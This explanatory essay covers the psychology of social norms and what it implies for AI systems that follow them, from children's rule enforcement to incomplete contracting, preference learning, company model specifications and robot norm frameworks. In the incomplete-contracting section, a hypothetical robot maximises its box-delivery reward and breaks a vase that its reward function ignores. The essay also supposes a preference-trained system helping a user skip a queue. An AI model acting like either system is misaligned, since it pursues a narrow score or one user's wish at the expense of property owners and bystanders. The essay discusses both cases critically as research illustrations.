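# What human norm psychology implies for building AI systems that follow social norms

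## What is a social norm, and how do people learn and keep one?

A social norm is a group's shared judgement that a behaviour is acceptable or unacceptable, which members uphold by how they respond to breaches. Norms govern how people dress, greet one another, divide food and speak to a superior. Every human culture seems to have them, and only a few become law. Researchers call the human capacities and motives for learning, following and enforcing norms "norm psychology". The subject has begun to interest people who build AI systems and robots, because a machine in an office, hospital or home works among rules that nobody has written down for it. Whether such a machine needs something like human norm psychology, or could manage with less, depends on what the human ability consists of.

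Suppose five people are standing in line in a bakery, though no sign tells them to, and a man walks past them to the counter. The woman who was next glares at him. A customer who has already paid tells him where the line ends. Both responses are sanctions. A sanction is any response that leaves someone worse off for breaking a norm, from silence or criticism to exclusion or a fine. The paying customer's response is also third-party punishment, which is a sanction from someone the breach did not harm.

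### What people do and what they approve of

A behaviour can be common without being a social norm. If everyone in an office usually eats lunch at noon but nobody minds when a colleague eats at two, eating at noon is just a habit. People can also all do something they all disapprove of, such as leaving dirty cups in the office sink. Psychologists call what people commonly do a descriptive norm and what they commonly approve of an injunctive norm. The term "descriptive norm" is slightly misleading, since common practice alone brings no sanctions.

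Before they can talk, infants seem to connect what people commonly do with what people approve of. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants’ understanding of social norms*, measured the pupils of 11-month-olds and found a surprise response when others disapproved of and excluded an individual who had behaved like everyone else, and also when others approved of an individual who had behaved differently. Pupil responses show only what infants expect, so this doesn't establish that they think anyone *ought* to behave like the rest. When older children see a group do one thing but react in favour of another, they may follow what the group does, as they did in *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children*, although it is hard to stage such a mismatch without the scene looking contrived.

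The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri builds her account of norms on this difference. In her view, people follow a social norm because they believe that enough of the people who matter to them follow it (an empirical expectation), and that enough of those people think it ought to be followed and may sanction anyone who does not (a normative expectation). As Gonzalez-Cabrera (2022) summarises her position in *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, following a social norm is conditional on what others who matter to us do or approve of, whereas many philosophers take moral norms to bind unconditionally.

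A traveller who queues at home but pushes forward with everybody else at a foreign bus stop has changed her beliefs about the people around her, not her character. On Bicchieri's account, a norm can collapse without any change in people's tastes if they come to think that others have stopped following it. It can also survive for years among people who privately dislike it if each of them believes that the rest are in favour. A newcomer therefore has to learn mainly what other people expect, which nobody can see directly.

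### The norm psychology hypothesis

The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich coined the term "norm psychology" in a 2006 chapter that tried to explain what kind of mind picks up such expectations. Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich, and the philosophers Daniel Kelly and Taylor Davis, belong to the same line of work. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, a critic of the programme, regards the 2006 framework as still representative of it.

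Sripada and Stich proposed that people learn and keep norms through a mechanism with two parts. The acquisition part starts working early in childhood and runs automatically. It detects cues that a norm exists in the surrounding culture, infers what the norm requires, and passes this to the implementation part. The implementation part stores the norm in a kind of database, detects violations, and motivates people to comply with the norm and punish violators. Later researchers added that learners tend to copy older and more prestigious people, or the majority.

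The hypothesis comes to four claims about people:

1. They learn norms fast, from little evidence and without teaching.
2. They readily treat arbitrary actions as rules.
3. They enforce rules on others, sometimes at a cost to themselves and when the breach did them no harm.
4. They come to value compliance itself, so that they keep norms even where a breach would probably go unpunished.

Sripada and Stich also held that natural selection shaped the machinery specifically for norms. Heyes disagrees and thinks children assemble much of it through social interaction. The four claims describe what people do, so they could all be true whichever view is right.

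Sripada and Stich's claim that people comply with norms as "ultimate ends" conflicts less than it seems to with Bicchieri's view that compliance depends on what others do and think. A person can care about keeping a rule for its own sake and stop caring once she no longer believes it is the rule in her group, much as someone can sincerely want to play fair in a game that others are also playing. Gonzalez-Cabrera treats this intrinsic motive as a matter of degree and suggests measuring it by how much a person's compliance varies with the external rewards for it. He thinks that most real compliance mixes intrinsic and instrumental motives, which seems right.

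### Children who correct a puppet

Much of the evidence for early rule enforcement comes from experiments with puppets. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) tested 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds. In one task, an adult got a block into the gutter at the end of a Styrofoam board in two ways, by pushing it with a bat and by tilting the board so that it slid. In the experimental version, the adult called the pushing "daxing" and treated the tilting as a mistake. In the control version, the adult presented both as things one could do and named neither. A puppet called Max then announced either that he was going to dax or just that he was going to show the child something, and tilted the board.

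The three-year-olds objected in openly normative words ("It does not go like this!") significantly more often when Max made a mistake than when he performed the same action in the control version. The two-year-olds showed no significant difference on this measure. When the experimenters also counted commands such as "Take the stick!", both age groups protested more at the mistake.

A weakness of this design is that children in the control version never learned a rule. Rakoczy and colleagues fixed this in a further study with 24 other three-year-olds. Every child learned the same game, in which players roll a red and blue block as a die and may put a block through a hole in a wall only when blue comes up. Max always built with the blocks, but he announced either that he would dax as well or that he would rather build. The children protested far more when he had said he would dax, a large effect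 (partial eta squared of 0.49 for normative protest alone and 0.70 with commands included). So three-year-olds understand that a game's rules apply only to the people playing it. Two-year-olds given a simpler game made the same distinction, but only through commands.

*Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015) examines how much a child's protest reveals. One worry is that Max said he would dax and then did something else, so a child who objects may be defending a rule or may only be pointing out that he used the wrong word. Silence is just as hard to interpret. Children who had intervened more in the warm-up tasks also protested more in the real ones (a correlation of 0.46), and Rakoczy and colleagues suspected that some of the quiet children had noticed the mistake but were shy.

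In these games an adult had taught the rule and given it a name. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) tested whether children would infer a norm when no one taught them a rule. Forty-eight three-year-olds watched an adult take an object and a makeshift tool out of her bag and do something pointless with them once, such as pushing the object forward with a piece of wood. A third of the children saw her do it for their benefit, a third saw a stranger at another table do it deliberately, and a third saw the stranger do it by accident ("Oops!"). The puppet then got much the same result with a different movement, and each child had four chances to object.

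Children who had seen a demonstration meant for them objected on an average of 1.56 of the four occasions, compared with 1.13 for those who had watched the stranger act deliberately and 0.38 for those who had seen an accident. In a second experiment, with 48 other children, the objects were junk (crumpled paper, a damaged snail shell) that the adult pulled out of a rubbish bag and laughed at. The averages dropped to 0.94, 0.81 and 0.19, in the same order.

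Based on these results, Schmidt and colleagues call three-year-olds "promiscuous normativists". The pattern across conditions is good evidence that children pick out deliberate acts as the ones that might carry a rule, and that a single example can be enough, but the label overstates the results. In the junk experiment, children who had watched a stranger act deliberately objected only about one time in five, and that count included telling on the puppet and showing it the other movement without any normative language. The experiment also found no significant difference between children who were taught and those who only watched, but with 16 children in each group, this does not establish that teaching adds nothing. Schmidt and colleagues accept that children cannot be treating every intentional act as a rule; they think children infer a rule when an act is deliberate, arbitrary and has no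 visible purpose beyond itself.

### Copying what serves no purpose

Older research on over-imitation points the same way. Over-imitation is copying actions that serve neither the task nor any enforced norm. Psychologists first saw it in three- and four-year-olds who watched an adult get a reward out of a transparent puzzle box and then copied even the steps that plainly did nothing. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reviews later work that found the same in adults and in several cultures, but found no sign of it in chimpanzees, bonobos or orangutans, which skip useless steps and go straight to the reward. Over-imitation cannot be explained entirely by people thinking the experimenter wants them to copy, because *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports high rates of it among children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment.

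However, people do not copy everything, and what they leave out is informative. *Children's distinct drive to reproduce costly rituals* (Zhao, Fong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether children would copy an adult when doing so meant winning fewer stickers. Ninety-three children aged four to six had three one-minute turns at dropping tokens into a tube. They won a sticker for each line the tokens reached, up to four per turn, so a quick child could win 12. One group first watched an adult spend most of the minute laying the tokens on the floor in three identical diamond patterns, alternating black and white and naming each colour, before putting any into the tube. Another group watched an adult put the tokens straight into the tube, but extremely slowly. In both demonstrations the adult won one sticker, so a child who copied faithfully on every turn would win three instead of 12. A control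 group saw no demonstration.

The children who had seen the slow adult ignored her pace and collected the maximum reward, while those who had seen the patterns reproduced them and gave up stickers to do so. Losing rewards therefore discourages children from copying an action that looks merely inefficient, but does so much less when the action looks like a ceremony. This fits the view in *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation* that children copy differently depending on whether they think they are learning a skill or a convention. Zhao and colleagues' result calls for some caution, because a row of diamonds is more noticeable than slowness, and the adult had introduced the demonstration as how to play the game, which is close to telling a child that the patterns belong to the rules. She also stayed in the room, so the result doesn't show whether the children would make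 the same sacrifice unwatched.

### Keeping norms, and learning how to punish

To show that people value compliance itself, a study has to rule out the simpler explanation that they fear consequences. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, invited 104 children aged three and a half to help set up a tea party. Each child chose items, then heard someone else recommend different ones, either as the norm for tea parties or as a personal preference. The children gave up their own choice more often for the norm, whether the speaker was an adult or another child. Deference to adults is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the children may still have wanted to avoid making a mistake in front of others.

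Heyes reports that norm psychologists rely on economic games for evidence about adults. Players who are anonymous and know that they will meet only once still give away more money than they have to, and they pay to punish others who contribute nothing to a common pot. Some pay to punish even when they were only watching. *The emergence of human prosociality*, a review of how children come to align with others, explains that punishment by onlookers matters because people may obey a norm just to avoid sanctions, but those who enforce it with nothing at stake seem to care about the group's way of doing things. These results are hard to explain by narrow self-interest and easier to explain by habit, since people who have spent their lives among neighbours who remember how they behave may go on behaving the same way in an anonymous laboratory game.

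People also have to learn *how* to enforce norms. Groups have informal rules about the proper response to a breach, which researchers call metanorms. In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026) tested whether adults pick these up by watching others. The final sample was 314 residents of Quebec, after 33 others were excluded, nearly all for failing an attention check. Participants read descriptions of 17 everyday breaches, such as a parent swearing at a daycare centre. They rated how inappropriate each one was and chose what they would do: nothing, talk about the person behind their back, avoid them in future, or make a derogatory remark to their face. Then, for each of 22 new breaches, they guessed how an anonymous earlier participant had responded and saw the real answer. Désilets and colleagues had selected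 those answers so that 15 of the 22 showed one kind of punishment, which was different for each group of participants. Finally, participants judged the original 17 breaches again.

Participants became slightly more likely to choose the kind of punishment they had watched. Among those who had watched mostly gossip, the model's estimate of the probability of choosing gossip rose from about 2.6 to 6.0 per cent, compared with a rise of about one percentage point in the other two groups. Avoidance rose from 1.2 to 2.7 per cent among those who had watched avoidance, and confrontation rose from 1.0 to 1.6 per cent among those who had watched confrontation. Each of these two increases was significantly larger than the increase in one comparison group but not the other. Punishment of all kinds went up, but every participant had watched a punitive crowd, so the increase may have come from watching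 punishment or from answering the same questions twice. The answers were hypothetical, and 293 of the 314 participants were women.

Still, people changed their answers about different breaches from the ones they had watched others punish, so they had learned something more general than a response to a particular offence. Their ratings of how inappropriate the breaches were did not change overall, so people can apparently adopt a group's way of punishing without changing their minds about what is wrong.

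### What a newcomer has to work with

A machine that joined a human group would encounter many norms, including many that no member could state. Heyes gives the example of how much eye contact is proper with a superior, an equal or a subordinate. Norms also vary between groups and between roles within a group. In Gonzalez-Cabrera's example, the Hadza of northern Tanzania allow only men who have become able to hunt big game to eat certain cuts of the animal. The proper response to a breach varies too. Désilets and colleagues cite a survey of 57 countries in which people in 26 of them rated verbal confrontation the most appropriate response, while Canadians and Americans generally preferred to do nothing.

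Children take years to learn social norms. Differences between societies in how generously children share begin to widen at around seven to ten years of age, according to *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*. Children can also adjust quickly, after only brief exposure to a new setting, as Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025) found in *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*. A newcomer needs to keep adjusting, because norms shift as people revise their beliefs about one another.

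Other people's reactions are also a poor guide to the norm. Before they had watched anyone else, the participants in Quebec chose to do nothing about 73 per cent of the time. They chose gossip in 12 per cent of cases and avoidance in 5, and neither tells the offender anything directly. In the other 10 per cent they chose a derogatory remark, which shows the offender that someone is annoyed but may not explain why. A learner who took silence for permission would often be wrong. Across the 39 breaches in the study, the worse people thought a breach was, the less often they chose to do nothing, with a rank correlation of −0.94. But that figure comes from pooling the answers of hundreds of people, and a newcomer usually has only a handful of bystanders to learn from.

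## Why not simply give an AI system the rules?

If other people's reactions are a poor guide to a group's norms, a developer could instead write the norms into an AI system's instructions or its reward function, the formula that scores the system's actions during training. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield argue that no such list of norms could be complete. They compare a reward function to an employment contract, which always leaves things out.

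### The robot and the vase

Their example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box it delivers. When the robot starts work, a vase is in its path. The reward function gives points for boxes and takes none away for broken vases, so the robot goes straight through the vase.

Suppose the employer hires a woman to do the same job and pays her for each box. Her written contract does not mention vases either, but she walks around the vase. Her contract also has implied terms, which come from the law and customs around it. If she breaks the vase, her employer may charge her for it or fire her, other employers may hear about it, and she may feel ashamed.

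More careful drafting would not close the gap. Economists have several explanations for why contracts are incomplete, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart in AI for each. Neither contract drafters nor AI designers can foresee every circumstance. Employers cannot prove in court everything that matters to them, just as designers cannot teach a machine every goal with known techniques. People also leave gaps in contracts on purpose, because they expect to know more later and can then renegotiate or let a judge decide. Similarly, a developer may plan to revise a reward function after seeing the system at work. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* draws the same parallel and adds that some sources of value are hard to measure.

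Stronger incentives can even make matters worse. When a worker has several tasks and her employer can measure only some of them, generous pay for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. The employer may do better to weaken an incentive, even one that is easy to enforce. A robot given a bigger bonus per box would presumably damage more furniture.

Adding "do not break vases" to the list would fix this case but not others. The worker might have a deadline that she can meet only by knocking the vase over. The boxes might hold equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients, and nobody might care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that building a community's norms into a machine is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They want machines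 that can predict how the surrounding community would judge an act, and that count predicted condemnation as a reason against it.

In this account, the worker avoids the vase when she concludes the community will sanction her for breaking it, and otherwise continues straight ahead. That seems too narrow. She may also avoid it because she knows somebody owns it and would be sorry to lose it, a reason that would hold even if nobody could ever find out who broke it.

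### Starting from punishment

Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast had already developed a theory of where a community's judgements come from. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) defines a normative social order as an equilibrium in which people act in line with their community's shared evaluations of behaviour. In an equilibrium, nobody would gain by being the only one to change their behaviour. Ordinary members can maintain this equilibrium by punishing whatever a "classification institution" labels punishable.

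The term comes from computer science, where a classifier sorts items into categories, as a spam filter does with email. In the 2014 article, a classification institution is an identifiable person or organisation, such as a court or the Law Speaker of medieval Iceland. Hadfield has since applied the term to common opinion too. For example, common opinion makes pushing into the queue at a bakery punishable.

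Most theories of norms try to explain why people comply, but Hadfield and Weingast focus on why anyone punishes, because if members of a group reliably punish the same acts, even selfish people will avoid those acts. Punishment is harder to explain than compliance, since the punisher bears the burden and others get most of the benefit. A reviewer of their later work notes in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, that they think people need more reason to help enforce the law than to obey it. They do not assume that the state will enforce the law, because ancient Athens and gold-rush California had legal order without a specialised enforcement agency or a state government.

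In Hadfield and Weingast's model, two buyers deal with the same seller period after period. The seller can sometimes profit by doing something that one of the buyers would consider a breach of contract. Each buyer has a private view of what counts as a breach, called an idiosyncratic logic. No court can force the seller to pay, so all a buyer can do is refuse to buy for one period.

If only the cheated buyer stops buying, that may not be enough to deter a seller from cheating. Suppose a seller earns 10 from each of two buyers per period and can save 15 by cheating one of them. If only the cheated buyer stays away in the next period, the seller loses 10 and is still 5 ahead. If both stay away, the seller loses 20, which is more than cheating saved. To deter the seller, the second buyer therefore has to punish a wrong done to someone else.

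The buyers can coordinate only if they agree on what counts as a breach, and neither can see the other's private judgments. A classification institution solves this by publishing a shared set of classifications, the "common logic", which will not match either buyer's opinions exactly. If a boycott costs a buyer 5 in lost trade and the common logic saves her 1 per period by deterring conduct she objects to, the boycott pays for itself after five periods. If it saves her only 0.1 per period, that takes fifty periods, and she may decide not to take part. Deterrence fails if either buyer drops out, so the institution has to benefit both enough to keep them participating.

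Hadfield and Weingast conclude that the classifications must be public, clear, stable and general enough for people to apply them to new cases. The institution must also reason impartially, hear evidence and settle ambiguities. Legal philosophers have compiled similar lists, but Hadfield and Weingast derive theirs from what the buyers need to coordinate, without assuming that anyone values fairness. Even an institution with all these features could not publish complete rules, because it cannot anticipate every circumstance the buyers will care about. The law that fills the gaps in contracts is also incomplete, so people have to predict how the institution would rule on a new case.

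The agents in this model pursue only their own interests, without feeling guilt or wanting to belong. If self-interest is enough to sustain norms, then a machine would not need human motives to take part in a normative order. It would need to predict how a community will classify and punish actions, and it would need something to lose. The second requirement is hard to meet, because a boycott costs a seller money but it is not obvious what an AI system would lose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield admit that external penalties seem hard to carry over to AI. They suggest an artificial counterpart to shame and guilt, in which the system registers a loss whenever it predicts that a community would judge its action wrongful.

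The model shows that self-interest can sustain a normative order in principle, but human norms may still depend on the less selfish motives in the norm psychology hypothesis. The model has only two buyers, so each knows that the whole arrangement depends on her. In a line of five at a bakery, one person's silence will not end queueing, so a selfish customer would leave someone else to glare at a person who cuts in. Norms survive even though the participants in Quebec said they would do nothing about most breaches.

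### Learning from preferences

Besides writing a list of rules or building a machine that reads its surroundings, developers can train a system on human preferences. In the usual method, people compare two of the system's outputs and pick the better one, and training then makes outputs of that kind more likely. Nobody has to write a rule about vases, because people will prefer the plans in which the vase survives. This is an advantage over a list, since people can often recognise a breach of a norm that they could not have stated.

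To turn choices into a score, researchers commonly assume that people choose better options more often, though not always. The probability that someone chooses option c is assumed to grow exponentially with its expected utility, E[U(c)], which is how good the person expects it to be: P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)]). The number β measures how consistently people choose what they value more. If one of two plans is one unit better, people pick it half the time when β is 0 and about 95 per cent of the time when β is 3. Training can then infer the utilities from the choices.

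*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to both the assumption and the goal. People depart from their own interests in systematic ways that a formula for random error does not capture. Without further assumptions, the same choices could even come from someone trying to get what they wanted *least*. Preferences also change over time and conflict across contexts.

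Their most important point for social norms is that preference-based methods do not distinguish what people want, all things considered, from what they judge acceptable by a particular standard. A man who is late for work may want to skip the line at the bakery and still agree that skipping it is wrong. A system that served his preferences would help him skip it. Adding up everyone's preferences would not solve this, because a popular preference can still be unacceptable.

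Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather align each AI system with norms suited to its social role, such as the role of a general-purpose assistant, and have everyone with a stake in the system agree on those norms. That is a better target for a machine that works among strangers, since it should consider the other people in line as well as its user. But the argument is mostly about what to aim for, and developers could pursue this aim with the same training method by asking people which response would be more *appropriate* from a hospital assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their arguments as brief and not decisive. Norms for a role are also incomplete, because everyone might agree on what a good hospital porter does without having considered unusual cases such as sacred vases.

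### Written standards that leave room for judgement

AI companies also publish long documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, released in January 2026, is the clearest case of a written standard that the model is not meant to follow like a rulebook. It replaced a list of standalone principles. In its announcement, Anthropic explains that models need to understand *why* the company wants them to behave in certain ways in order to apply broad principles to new situations. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document directly in training, to produce synthetic data and to rank responses.

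Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, because judgement can adapt to situations that a rule's author did not foresee. It accepts that relying on judgement makes a model less predictable and harder to evaluate, so it keeps clear rules for cases where mistakes would be very harmful, where a model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or where people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. Azar mentions a ban on helping with biological weapons as one of the hard constraints. *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (Axios, 2026) calls the approach a bet that training models to reason about values, and not only to follow guardrails, will be safer and more durable than rushing to release them.

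OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI expects to keep revising it. *Model Release Notes* (2026) records an update on 18 August that expanded the principles on how models should relate to teenagers, clarified what to do when a user's question rests on a false premise, and removed guidance that newer models had made obsolete. In contract terms, this is planned renegotiation. When the company finds a gap, it fills it in the next version, but the model still has to deal with whatever comes up before then.

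### Would good judgement be enough?

The incomplete-contracting argument shows that fixed rules leave gaps. Anthropic has in effect accepted this, and OpenAI's revisions fit it too. The second half of the argument, that any robust solution will need normative resources from outside the reward structure, is less secure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield offer it as a conjecture, but in their conclusion they write that alignment will "inevitably" require machines to do what people do. Their robot knew nothing except its reward function. A current language model has learned from a huge amount of text about breakages, apologies and angry owners, and it can work out without a local informant that a robot carrying boxes should go around a vase. The argument does not show that general knowledge and good judgement would fill the gaps badly.

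The complications they raise show how much judgement can do. Anyone who understands what people care about can see that trauma patients matter more than an ordinary vase. The deadline is harder, but a sensible worker could weigh the price of the vase against the consequences of a late delivery, or ask. Thinking carefully about vases in general, however, won't reveal what these particular patients believe about the sacred one. A system with good judgement might notice the flowers and candles around it and ask someone. It would then be relying on the community for the answer, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say it must, though it might need nothing more specialised than the ability to look, ask and understand.

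Hadfield and Weingast's model points to a further problem that better judgement alone would not solve. A buyer deciding whether to boycott a seller needs a sensible view of what the seller did, but she also has to expect the other buyer and the seller to classify it the same way. Likewise, an AI system's judgement, however wise, remains idiosyncratic until it matches what the people around it expect of one another. This matters most for norms that could just as well have been different, such as how much eye contact to make with a superior or who may eat which cut of an animal. An AI system may have learned the usual answers in training and still be wrong about the group it is dealing with, or about a norm that changed last month.

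Whether judgement is enough therefore depends partly on how many gaps in a machine's instructions are of this local kind, which nobody seems to have counted. It also depends on whether a general-purpose model can learn a local rule by watching people and asking them questions. Vases are a poor test of that, because a model can get them right from its training data alone. A better test would use a rule that the model could not have learned from that data or worked out by considering anyone's welfare.

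## What abilities would a norm-competent machine need?

A new employee at a care home has no written rules for where she can walk without disturbing the residents, when she may change the television channel, or how people line up for snacks. She learns these things by watching and by noticing when someone looks annoyed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *NormGym* to ask how well a care robot would manage in her place.

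Researchers have drawn up several lists of the abilities a norm-competent robot would need. The lists differ partly because the researchers want different things from the robot. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, want a partner that people would accept as morally competent. Gillian Hadfield and her co-authors want a machine that, like a newcomer, can learn whatever rules a group enforces. A lab at Johns Hopkins University wants a machine that reasons well about right and wrong.

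### Five components of moral competence

Malle and Scheutz started from what ordinary people expect of one another. In *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014), they argued that any robot that works with people or looks after them needs moral competence, which they divided into four parts. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015), they listed five: a system of norms, a moral vocabulary, moral judgement, moral decision and action, and moral communication. Their norms include table manners, so the framework covers social conventions as well as morality.

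Norms guide what people do in a particular setting, which they recognise from cues such as the room, the time of day and who is in charge. Specific rules (don't eat with your fingers) serve broader principles (be polite to the elderly), which serve values such as respect, and their order of importance changes with the setting. A robot would need to know which norms apply where, learn new ones, and change how it ranks them when the setting changes. By 2019, engineers had programmed norms into an eldercare robot, and Scheutz and a colleague had written algorithms that derive explicit norms from observed behaviour.

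People also need words for norms, breaches and responses to breaches, such as blaming, excusing and forgiving. Malle and Scheutz expected engineers to build this vocabulary as a structured set of keywords. Language models have since made it the easiest component to supply. They use these words fluently but may apply them to the wrong acts.

Moral judgement starts with spotting a breach, but blame requires further reasoning. Malle and Scheutz give the example of Sharon, who takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying. About 75 per cent of people think she did it intentionally. Learning that she was homeless and needed a shirt removes the remaining doubt, while learning that she forgot to take it off in the fitting room should lead people to conclude that it was an accident. A robot would have to use such details to work out what she caused, what she intended and what she could have done differently.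 Being homeless makes the act look more deliberate but may also make it more forgivable, so the robot could not simply score each detail as more or less guilty. Malle and Scheutz doubt that a robot needs emotions for any of this, but they warn that a robot that talks about a serious wrong without any sign of concern may upset people.

A machine that can detect breaches may still behave badly. Young children notice many breaches while they still struggle to fit norms into their own plans. A robot would have to compare its options, look for missing information, choose, and reconsider if something changed. An interview about the project (Brown University, 2014) describes a hard case in which a cancer patient begs a medical robot for more morphine and the supervising doctor cannot be reached. Malle and Scheutz think such a robot could make moral decisions without free will in any deep metaphysical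 sense, but it would have to learn from blame for there to be much point in blaming it. One early planner from Scheutz's lab is designed to follow as many norms as possible and penalises breaches of stronger norms more heavily.

Finally, people regulate one another by talking. A robot would need to say when somebody has broken a norm and explain its own breaches, giving reasons if it acted deliberately and causes if it did not. It would also need tact, because people will probably see robots as low in status and may resent criticism from them. Malle and Scheutz suggest that a robot withhold criticism unless, for example, someone's safety is at stake. In the later handbook chapter *Learning How to Behave*, they judged that robots had "at best rudimentary moral competence".

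This framework lets engineers build and test components separately, because a machine can have some without the others. But Malle and Scheutz list what would convince people that a robot is competent, and say they are not defining "true" moral competence. They suggest that people will treat a robot as a moral agent if it seems to have norms and at least one other component. People might therefore trust a robot that apologises well more than its knowledge of norms justifies.

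### Writing a norm down

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, examine the first component more closely. They define a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a certain context, provided that enough members of the community follow it and demand that others do. The definition omits sanctions because a community might never have needed any to uphold the norm. To comply, a person has to follow the instruction *because* others follow and demand it, so a man who keeps quiet in a library only because he has a sore throat is not complying with the norm.

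They identify six properties of human norms:

1. Norms can be prescriptions, prohibitions or permissions.
2. They apply in particular contexts.
3. Most members of the community comply, and know that others do.
4. Demand comes in degrees, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden" and from "suggested" to "required".
5. When norms conflict, people can use these degrees to decide which breach would be worse.
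6. The norms for a setting have some internal organisation, probably a network with the most widely shared norms at its centre.

A robot's format for norms should be able to represent all of this. Malle, Bello and Scheutz suggest treating a norm as a relation between an action and a context, D(A, C), where D can take any value from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed). The more obvious notation is a conditional, C → D(A), which means that in context C, action A is prescribed, prohibited or permitted. But standard logic treats a conditional as true whenever its first half is false, so "If you are in a library, you must shout" would be true of everyone who is not in a library.

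Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, add the community to the formula and give an example of a scale from −1 to +1:

N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

S is the community, C the context and A the action. D is the type of norm, f is its force, and P is the extent to which the community obeys it. With invented numbers, a library's norm about noise might be:

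⟨users of the town library, reading room, talk at normal volume, −0.7, 0.9⟩

The −0.7 means that people strongly disapprove of talking there (0.15 on the 0-to-1 scale). The 0.9 means that nine in ten visitors keep their voices down.

A norm's force and people's obedience to it usually rise together, but a robot should store them separately. When a norm is fading, people may still demand that others follow it after many have stopped obeying. The 2019 paper mentions a proposal to treat obedience as the width of a confidence interval around the force, which seems to confuse how many people obey with how uncertain the robot is. A robot could be certain that only half the visitors keep quiet, or very unsure whether nearly all of them do.

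### From the library to the café

Suppose the robot leaves the library and enters a café. The values below are again invented.

| Action | Library | Café |
|---|---|---|
| Talk at normal volume | −0.7 | 0 |
| Eat a pastry | −0.8 | 0 |
| Order something before sitting down | no entry | +0.6 |
| Wait in line at the counter | +0.8 | +0.8 |

Talking goes from discouraged to optional, a new norm about ordering becomes active, and queueing stays the same. A zero means that people in the café may talk or not as they like. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) points out that being free to choose what to read is also a norm. "No entry" means only that the robot knows of no norm, and a robot that mistook this for permission would soon get into trouble.

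The robot needs a way to tell which column to use. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil explored two possible models in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* (2017), and the 2019 paper describes how each could work. In one, the robot collects features of the scene until it can identify it as, for example, a library, which activates all the library norms together. In the other, each feature activates its own norms, without the robot ever identifying the scene. A chair activates norms about sitting, and a person giving a speech activates norms about interrupting. Because features tend to occur together, this should usually activate the right set of norms.

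In a library with a coffee counter in the corner, a robot that has to name the scene will probably get half of it wrong, while a robot that responds to features can queue at the counter and whisper near the shelves. But the second robot might also whisper in a café with decorative bookshelves. Malle, Bello and Scheutz don't know which approach people use. They suggest that guesses about the scene and guesses about the norms could be used to correct each other, which would help in the decorated café because everybody there is chatting next to the books.

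They also wrote that the machines of 2019 could not recognise the relations that define a context, such as who is doing what in which role. This is out of date for simple scenes, because current language models can interpret photographs. A room full of people whose roles become clear only over an afternoon is a harder case. Their practical advice to limit a robot to a particular setting still makes sense, because a robot that works only in a nursing home has fewer contexts to tell apart, and its designers can tell it which cues to look for.

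Active norms then have to influence what the robot does. In the 2019 design, a prescription creates a goal, a permission confirms a goal the robot already has, and a prohibition stops the robot from pursuing one. Checking every plan against every prohibition could take far too long, because a robot with five possible actions at each step has nearly ten million possible ten-step plans. Malle, Bello and Scheutz therefore suggest planning mainly from the prescriptions for the current context, which they consider safe to pursue if the robot has activated the right ones. When a goal matches none of them, the robot could ask someone. This shortcut is risky because the robot that broke the vase was also doing what its employer had prescribed.

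### What people list and what they recognise

Malle's group has also studied which norms people have in mind when they look at a scene. They showed each of 80 online participants pictures of four everyday scenes, such as a restaurant, from a set of eight. For each picture, participants had a minute to type either what one is "supposed to do here" or what one is "not allowed to do here". On average they produced between 3.7 and 7.4 norms per scene, with about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions.

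Malle, Bello and Scheutz report that in the group's early data, 94 per cent of people named the most popular norm, but only 21 per cent named the eighth most popular. People also tended to type the widely shared norms first, which fits the idea of a network with a core.

The norms differed a great deal between scenes. Malle and colleagues took the ten most popular prescriptions and the ten most popular prohibitions for each of the eight scenes. Of these, 70 of the 80 prescriptions and 37 of the 80 prohibitions appeared in only one scene.

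In another study, 100 participants looked at four scenes and pressed a key to say whether each of 14 actions was prescribed there (or, for other participants, prohibited). Half the actions came from the lists for that scene and half from the lists for other scenes. Participants quickly and almost unanimously accepted the prescriptions that belonged to the scene, but they recognised prohibitions more slowly and less reliably.

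Malle and colleagues' conclusion that norms are highly specific to their context is too strong, because participants rejected the prescriptions borrowed from other scenes only about half the time. A general norm, such as being polite to the staff, can hold in a library without being one that comes to mind there. The eight scenes were also very different from one another, and more similar places, such as a library and a museum, would presumably have shared more norms.

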